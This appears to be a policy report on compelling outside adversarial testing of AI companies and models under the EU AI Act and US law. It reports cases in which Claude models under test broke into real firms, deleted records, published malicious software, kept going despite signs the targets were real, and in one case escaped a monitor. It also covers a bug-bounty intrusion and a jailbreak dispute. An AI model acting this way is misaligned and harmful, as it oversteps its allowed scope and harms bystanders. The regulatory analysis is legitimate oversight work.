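Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which contained contact details for some customers and partners, and basic account records. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights, and that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It also said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to products that other companies supply. The 12 hours in the title of TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* start after those attempts.

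Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the bug bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said in its report that it had minimized its access to data, in line with accepted practice. Alex Stamos, who heads information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and thought the discovery was serious. He said connecting outside software to company systems is a problem for the whole industry, but Anthropic could have handled it better.

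Cathedral may have found a serious weakness and broken the rules while doing so. Under the May rules, if they still applied in October, researchers could go no further than necessary to prove that a flaw existed, and could not access communications except inadvertently. Opening internal chat messages seems to violate those limits unless it happened by accident. Researchers also needed Anthropic's written permission before telling anyone else about a flaw. A Trump administration official said that Cathedral's report had circulated among government agencies, but it isn't clear whether Anthropic had agreed to that.

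Like Tiversa in the LabMD case, Cathedral had a commercial interest in a dramatic result, since it sells security services and three federal agencies had recently hired it. Anthropic had an interest in making the intrusion look small. In a compulsory test, an official could have examined the attackers' logs and decided what they did. The NRC's inspectors judge mock attacks, and the ECB's test managers follow a bank's test from week to week. No official did so in this case, so the public has two accounts from interested parties and the opinion of one outside expert.

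### Tests that harmed bystanders

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, that it had missed in its first search.

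In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left the internet connected because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic. The models went looking for the hidden information and found real companies:

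- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.
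- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

The victims had no part in the tests, as if a mock adversary force had left the plant and raided a nearby business. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three victim organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as their developers intend. It thought the models had attacked real companies because they believed everything was simulated. In September Anthropic revised that explanation. It reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident with altered evidence, and found that clearer signs of a real environment barely changed what the model did. It stopped only when the evidence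 was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly.

The later explanation is better supported, because it rests on experiments as well as what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Still, nobody had checked properly that the test environment was sealed or watched the runs as they happened, and Anthropic's instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. A European bank's testers would have had an approved scope and a control team that could suspend the attack.

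Sealing the environment properly would not solve the whole problem, because some testers want a live connection for realism. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A regulator that ordered such a test would have to decide beforehand who watches the model and who compensates any bystander who is harmed. For banks, DORA makes the firm responsible and requires the testers to carry insurance.

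### How far the nuclear comparison holds

| Feature | Mock attack on a nuclear plant | Attack on an AI company | Test of a model's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official description of the threat | The design basis threat | No close equivalent | No close equivalent |
| Agreed definition of failure | Loss of a complete target set | Clear for stolen weights, unclear for lesser intrusions | Often disputed, and usually a matter of how often |
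| A licence to lose | Yes | No close equivalent | No close equivalent |
| A fixed site | Yes | No, since suppliers and contractors are part of the target | No, since companies keep changing the model |
| A safe way to simulate harm | Blanks and laser beams | Usually, if attackers stop once they prove access | Difficult when the model can act on real systems |
| Secrecy of results | Totals public, details secret | Mostly up to the company | Mostly up to the company |

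The missing threat description matters because the design basis threat limits what a plant has to withstand. Nobody has set a similar limit for AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues found that companies and their evaluators usually do not publish a substantive account of the attackers they consider. Anthropic's bug bounty excludes break-ins at its buildings, help from insiders and deception of its staff. The NRC's official attackers may have an accomplice inside the plant, and a bank's red team may send employees fake login pages, so the bounty tests defences against a more limited attacker. Government officials were worried about a much stronger attacker. One official told the Washington Post that if "a bunch of kids" could get into Anthropic, the Chinese might not be far behind. Cathedral showed that Anthropic's defences had a hole, but without an agreed description of the attacker,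 nobody can say whether those defences fell below the required standard.

For an attack on the company, a natural definition of failure would be theft of the complete weights, and Anthropic passed by that definition. A regulator would also have to decide whether losing salary records or internal discussions of advanced models counts as failure, since these are worth protecting too.

Failure is harder to define for a model's conduct, because the same answer can help an attacker or a defender. In June 2026 a dispute broke out over a jailbreak that Amazon had found in Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the jailbreak let the model write "proofs of concept", which show that a software flaw is real. Security teams often use them to understand and fix flaws. Amazon saw the result as a failure of the safeguards, but Katie Moussouris,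 who runs the company Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said that the prompts supported defensive work.

Even when everyone agrees that an action is harmful, a model may take it on one run and not the next. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. A regulator would have to choose an acceptable rate and trust the simulation. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was, so their rate against real targets could be quite different.

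AI companies have no licence comparable to a reactor's. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments at the end of 2025, the assessments were voluntary and depended on the companies' goodwill. The European Commission has since gained the power to evaluate the most capable models itself. AI companies also have no equivalent of a reactor's security plan, which the NRC can check between mock attacks. They publish safety policies, but mostly write the commitments themselves.

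An AI company has a less obvious boundary to test than a nuclear plant, where a fence makes it fairly clear what the guards must defend. Cathedral got into Anthropic through other companies' products. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) covered claims that outsiders had gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic had provided only to selected users, and quoted a specialist who said the weak point was a contractor. A test confined to a company's own computers would have missed both routes. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for people who report flaws, excludes its suppliers' systems.

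Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, or to the software around it, can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. The three-year interval that regulators use for nuclear plants and banks would therefore be far too long for testing a model's conduct, though it might suit parts of a company's security that change more slowly, such as the locks on its buildings. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic deep reviews with extra reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring.

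Of the features of the NRC's testing, secrecy transfers most easily to AI, because AI companies also have good reasons to hide the details of a successful attack. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so one company's fix doesn't make it safe to publish. But the NRC decides what to withhold and must still report totals to Congress. AI companies usually negotiate confidential contracts with their evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues write that the companies can substantially influence what gets tested and published. Anthropic voluntarily released a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis.

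### What in-house tests miss and what outsiders need

Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal that its models could misbehave so severely. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. The accident revealed more than the planned tests, partly because the environment was real. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring tools would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that no real harm was occurring.

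Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders can correct for groupthink and for commercial pressure to release a model on time. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but some evidence supports it. British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Outsiders aren't a complete remedy, though. Irregular, an outside partner, also missed the open internet connection.

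How much outsiders find depends on what the company lets them see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

1. With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. They get little other information. This could suit a minor update.
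2. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and get substantial information about how the company built and tested it. This could suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
3. With white-box access, they can examine all of the model's internals and retrain it, and they get comprehensive information. This could suit a very large jump in capability, or a release that depends on the test results.

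Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only the access ordinary users have. A tester with that access may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when its safeguards are hiding it. Outside evaluators can also have much less time than a red team testing a European bank, which gets at least 12 weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside organisations, one of them the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

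White-box testing helps to show how much harm a thief might do with stolen weights, and so how strong the company's security needs to be. Such a thief could retrain the model and probably remove many of its safeguards. An ordinary attacker couldn't retrain it, so white-box access may look unfair to the company, but it serves a purpose similar to the "leg-up" in a bank's test.

Giving testers deeper access also gives thieves more people to target. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers could leak a company's secrets or use a version of the model without safeguards to carry out an attack. They think companies can manage these risks with measures used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything a tester does, and secure rooms for reading documents. That is probably right for most tests, but some of the technical tools for examining a model without exposing it are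 still too slow or cumbersome to use at scale.

### Legal protection for testers

An unauthorised tester does much the same things as a burglar, so one acting in good faith needs some assurance against being sued or prosecuted. Anthropic promises in its bounty rules not to take legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow them, but it decides "in our sole determination" who qualifies. Cathedral's dispute shows the weakness of that promise, since a company that dislikes a finding, or the publicity around it, also judges whether the researcher deserves protection.

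The promise covers only Anthropic's own legal claims. It can't stop legal action by a prosecutor or by a supplier whose software the tester exploited. Cathedral told the software makers about the flaws, but telling them didn't give it permission to exploit those flaws. People who test Claude's conduct may have even less protection, because the bounty rules exclude jailbreaks.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments and developers create safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, on condition that testers follow established good practice. The condition matters because the test escapes show that even authorised testers can harm strangers, and a blanket immunity would leave the victims with nobody to sue. A law that compelled companies to admit testers could remove the need for those companies to excuse the testing, but testers would still need the consent of the companies'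 suppliers. DORA handles supplier consent through banks' contracts with their suppliers.

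## Can the European Union require outside testing of AI models?

The European Union's AI Act provides two ways to require testing of an AI model. Article 55 requires a model's provider to run adversarial tests, but the provider may use its own staff. Article 92 allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission has held this power since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have used it.

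Article 55 applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can try to show that its model is less capable than the presumption suggests, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. But a provider can't use its safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the category, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs continuous assessment.

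### What providers must test themselves

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art tools, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by that date, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

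Article 55 doesn't specify who must do the testing. The part of the Act's preamble that explains the duty, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one suggests that a provider can comply by using an in-house red team.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described a stricter duty in November 2026, when she told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have external experts test them (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Act's text doesn't go that far. She may have had in mind the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts finished in July 2025 and companies can follow to show they comply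 with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories and calls Meta the most prominent company that stayed out.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a cycle in which a signatory identifies systemic risks, tests for them, and decides whether they are acceptable before it develops or releases the model any further. The Code's chapter on safety and security makes outside testing the normal practice. In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions:

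1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or has an established record. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on tests of the relevant dangerous abilities, and the company must know of no other change that would make it riskier.
2. The company can't find a qualified evaluator although it started looking early, for example through a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

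The first exception seems reasonable for minor updates, and a company would struggle to use it for a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors. The second is more worrying because, according to Christoph, few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. If they are all busy, a company could release its most capable model without outside testing and still comply with the Code.

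Under the Code, evaluators must know the subject, have adequate security, and agree to protect confidential information. The company must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. It must also offer some independent evaluators free access after release. It promises not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules, which is firmer protection than Anthropic's bug bounty offers.

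The company still chooses its evaluators, and the Code doesn't let the Commission approve the plan of attack the way a bank's supervisor does. A signatory that skipped an outside test without a valid exception could also argue that its internal tests satisfied Article 55. It would then have to convince the Commission that those tests were adequate, as a company outside the Code must from the start.

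### When the Commission may test a model

The Commission uses its power through the AI Office, the department that supervises general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks across the EU, without requesting information first. The Act mentions a formal alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists as a typical reason to begin, though the words "in particular" suggest that the AI Office could act without one.

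On either ground, the Act requires the AI Office to first consult a board of representatives from the member states, but not to get the board's agreement.

A check on compliance would probably go like this:

1. The AI Office may invite the provider to a "structured dialogue" about its tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission formally requests documents or other information. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it must explain the purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
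3. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office consults the board, and the Commission demands access to the model.
4. Commission staff or independent experts evaluate the model.
5. The Commission may then ask the provider to take corrective measures, and can fine it for refusing.

The Act doesn't define "evaluation", but Article 55 treats adversarial testing as part of model evaluation, so the word very probably covers it in Article 92 too. The Commission could then try to bypass a model's safeguards, or give the model a task and watch for harmful behaviour. The Commission also decides what to test, so its evaluations are much closer to a nuclear mock attack designed by NRC inspectors than to a test a company arranges for itself.

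The European Commission's power to demand corrections depends partly on evaluating the model first. Its *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where that is necessary and appropriate, and this does not explicitly require an evaluation. Finally, it can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright.

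The compliance measure in Article 93 doesn't cover Article 55, which requires adversarial testing. The Commission could fine a company for neglecting these tests, but it couldn't use the measure to make the company do them. It would have to evaluate the model itself or argue that withdrawing the model was justified. The omission may be a drafting mistake, since adversarial testing matters at least as much as the copyright paperwork that the measure does cover.

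Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models' access to the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Article 93 contradicts the first point. His practical objection, that a withdrawal order achieves little if people can still get the model online, is stronger.

### Access, experts and the provider's rights

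The practical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must specify in each decision what access it wants, how the provider should supply it, and by when. The options go well beyond ordinary use of a model:

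- access through a programming interface, with minimum speed and capacity if the test needs them
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running
- any level of access that the company gives its own employees, and possibly more

The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, so the Commission would need a reason to demand a model's weights for a test it could run through an ordinary interface. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. These rules would give testers much more than the ordinary user access most outside evaluators get.

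The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This stops the provider from studying the tests and preparing its next model to pass them. But if a tester copied the weights, or a model under test attacked somebody else's systems, the provider might have no record of what happened. The Commission would be wise to keep its own logs, although the regulation doesn't explicitly require it to.

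The Commission can choose experts by publishing a call for applicants and keeping a standing list, by appointing members of its scientific panel directly, or by hiring people under the EU's general financial rules. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors during at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must also declare their interests.

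A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them. A strict ban would have excluded a firm such as Irregular, which built the cybersecurity tests from which Anthropic's models escaped, but it might also have excluded many of the people who know how to test these models. The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before, presumably because an expert who depends on it for work may be reluctant to disagree with it.

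The Commission must assess experts' security procedures before appointing them, and the experts must maintain those procedures and protect the provider's secrets throughout their appointment. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the objection gives the Commission grounds to dismiss the expert only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. A reasonable suspicion of bias could easily be insufficient.

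Providers have stronger rights once the Commission is considering a fine. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be no more than 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file under strict conditions. If the Commission plans to disclose something the provider considers secret, it must give the provider a week to object.

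The regulation provides no comparable hearing before the Commission demands access. The structured dialogue could serve as one, but it is optional. A company could ask the EU's courts to annul the demand, but under the EU treaties a lawsuit doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension. A British telecoms company, by contrast, usually doesn't have to obey Ofcom's order to test until the deadline to appeal has passed.

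### Who pays, and what a refusal costs

Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation states who pays for an Article 92 evaluation. The Commission presumably pays the experts it appoints, since they work on its behalf and nothing authorizes it to bill the provider. The provider must supply access and would probably bear its own costs of doing so. Computing could become expensive if the Commission wanted to run a large model thousands of times, and the provider might dispute that cost. Under Article 55, the provider is responsible for testing and pays for it.

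According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to breaking the Act's other rules for these models, including the duty to carry out adversarial tests. Christoph instead gives a maximum of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing access. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a range for the whole Act that goes up to 7 percent or €35 million.

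The percentage becomes the higher figure once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million for refusing. Unlike Ofcom's and the ECB's penalties, the fine might not be able to grow with each day of refusal. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" where it explains how to calculate an amount, but it does not clearly authorise the Commission to impose them. A very rich company might decide that the fine was worth paying, although the Commission could then try to keep its model off the market.

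Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may order interim measures in urgent cases if there appears to be a breach of the Act. It can do this before it opens formal proceedings, and the measures can include stopping a company from making a model available. A provider might challenge this, because Articles 92 and 101 require the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, and an interim ban looks more like a new power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict models, so the regulation only lets it act sooner.

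### Could the Commission attack the company?

Article 92 is a much weaker basis for testing an AI company's own security by attacking it. The best argument for using it this way relies on the first ground for an evaluation, checking compliance with the Act. The Act requires providers to protect their models and physical infrastructure against attack, and the Commission might say that it can't judge that protection without testing it. The implementing regulation supports this argument by letting the Commission demand access to the hosting infrastructure.

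On the other hand, Article 92 allows evaluations "of the general-purpose AI model", not of the company. It also relies on cooperation, since the Commission has to request access and explain why. A test could still surprise the company's security staff if a few managers kept the request to themselves, as a bank's control team does. But the Act doesn't require this secrecy, and it contains nothing about deceiving employees or entering buildings. The EU wrote an explicit duty into law when it wanted covert attacks on banks' live systems.

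The Commission could probably ask for an ordinary employee's account and see whether a tester could use it to copy the weights. This would resemble a bank test that starts with a "leg-up", and it would measure how well the company protects the model from a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Sending fake login pages to staff would be much harder to justify, as would searching for salary records like the ones Cathedral reached at Anthropic, which have little to do with the model.

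Suppliers are a difficulty here too, because Article 92 requires the provider of the model, but not a cloud company that hosts it, to give access.

The Code of Practice comes closer to requiring this kind of attack. Signatories must write a "security goal" that names the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including outsiders and insiders, and the Code suggests red-team exercises against their own networks. Unlike nuclear plants, which can't write their own design basis threat, each company writes its own goal and so partly decides how hard its test will be.

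### Are unreleased models covered?

The Act is least clear about models that have not yet been released. AI companies often want to know whether a model is dangerous before they release it, and the test escapes of 2026 involved models that companies were still studying. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A separate provision exempts research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market, though MLex notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

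The Commission nevertheless expects providers to start assessing risks early. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and later versions by the same provider count as the same model. Providers must assess risks throughout that life. They may also have to notify the Commission before training starts if they expect it to pass the computing threshold.

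The two positions are compatible if a company takes on the duties by putting a model on the EU market, but those duties then also cover how it developed the model. The hardest cases are models that the company never sells. According to the Commission's FAQ, "placing on the market" includes using a model for internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count, and that it would consider each incident separately.

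The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the exemption, so the following table is a best guess:

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model on sale in the EU | Yes | The company has placed it on the market |
| An early version of a model that the company later sells in the EU | Probably, at least once the model is on sale | The Commission treats every stage of development as the same model |
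| An unreleased model that runs a service customers depend on | Probably | The Commission counts essential internal use as placing on the market |
| A research model used only in sealed tests | Probably not | The research exemption |
| A research model that escapes and attacks a European company | Disputed | The Commission thinks the Act applies, but the text is unclear |

Commission officials seem to have more than one theory about the last case. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, one official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. But the Act defines placing on the market as supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity", and a company whose model escapes by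 accident hasn't supplied it to anybody. The theory is still appealing, because the victims of an escaped model are no better off if it was only a prototype.

The exception for real-world testing might apply, since the models acted on real systems. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This definition better fits a test whose organisers chose to connect a model to the internet than one whose organisers believed the model was sealed off.

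People familiar with the Commission's plans described a third theory in December 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory seems the strongest of the three, at least for models the company later sold, because the violation would be poor assessment of a marketed model and the Commission wouldn't have to treat the escape as a kind of sale. It would cover the incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 if Anthropic later sold the finished model in the EU, but probably not the one with the internal research model, unless that model also reached the market.

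Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case did not give companies enough legal certainty. If the exemption did cover escaped models, he said, the Act would need updating. Companies can also point out that the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened before the Commission could fine anyone, although the duties themselves had applied for almost a year.

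### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By early December 2026 the Commission had questioned both companies several times without opening formal proceedings. It was already talking to them on 31 July, two days before its powers began. Officials said then that both companies had informed them before making the incidents public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More than 30 companies had to answer questions about copyright and training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models received separate questions about security, independent external evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported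 that they included OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If so, further written questions may not reveal much, and a direct evaluation would be more useful.

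On 4 December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though some news reports already call these requests an investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January.

There is no public sign of a decision demanding access under Article 92. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the companies seem to have agreed. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, ENISA got access to OpenAI's model within about a week of its release in September. Anthropic agreed in principle in June but took more than three months to provide access to Mythos.

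The agreement followed some pressure. Thirty members of the European Parliament had called for ENISA to get access, and a Commission spokesperson had said the Commission would, if needed, make sure it got access to Mythos once its powers began in August (quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Article 92 may therefore have had some effect before anyone used it, although the Commission has not said whether the pressure changed Anthropic's mind.

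The Commission can evaluate a model without first opening formal proceedings. If it finds the companies' latest answers insufficient, it could consult the member states' board and demand access straight away. But it may not have enough staff to do this. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and cites the group Pour Demain's recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

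## Can the US or UK government require outside testing of AI?

No US federal statute in force appears to require private AI developers to admit outside testers. In a statement quoted in June 2026 by the blogger thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Representative Lori Trahan said no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems, and no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. A month later, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treated compulsory testing before release as something Congress might consider. In early December, advocates were still urging Congress to act, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

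Without a statute, presidents have used a reporting duty, a voluntary framework and export controls.

### The reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold the EU later used. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their red-team tests, but they did not have to let anyone else test the model.

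The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect these reports every quarter, but never finished it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

The Act might support a stronger demand than Biden made, because section 705 lets the president inspect a company's "premises or property" as well as require reports. But an inspection has to serve the Act's own purposes, which mostly concern defence supplies, and a power to inspect a data centre doesn't obviously include a power to break into it. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is trivial for an AI company, though its executives might worry more about the maximum prison term of one year.

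### The voluntary framework of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's order of 2 June, told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

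The order does not compel any of this. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service noted that the framework could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. The framework also concentrates on hacking, so a company could join and never face a government test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

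A mandatory version would have needed a legal basis that the order doesn't cite. According to Just Security, an online law journal, courts would quickly have blocked a permit system with no plausible support in a statute.

However, section 3(c) limits only what that section of the order authorises, and a later clause preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

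### How a letter took two models offline

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

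The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, and argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify a recall. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision. S&P Global reported him as saying that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

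 He also said that the US government makes its own independent assessments of such models.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export licence for something. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. This one cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to every foreigner in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls that unprecedented.

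Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the more basic problem that using a model may not be an export at all. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology to them, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Fable's users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers to an enormous number of questions, a technique called distillation. But the department's rules don't count sharing a program's machine-readable form as this kind of export, even though an engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the original code from it.

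That argument seems strong for ordinary customers. It is much weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because access to weights probably counts as a release. An order limited to those employees would be harder to challenge and could still badly disrupt a company.

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the government lifted the restrictions, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government let approved organisations use Mythos again from 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

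Export controls are an indirect way to require testing. They let the department stop a company from sharing a model with foreigners, but they don't let it enter the company or run an attack. The department can attach conditions to a licence, so it could presumably make an outside test one of them. The letter of 26 June came close to such a bargain. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter recorded a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without explaining what that meant. Export controls would have little effect on a company that kept a model in-house and let only American staff use it.

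Anthropic had already accepted outside testing. It says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped to attack Fable's safeguards before launch, and that their testing and its own took thousands of hours in total. The testing gave Anthropic no legal protection against the letter.

### Does this amount to licensing?

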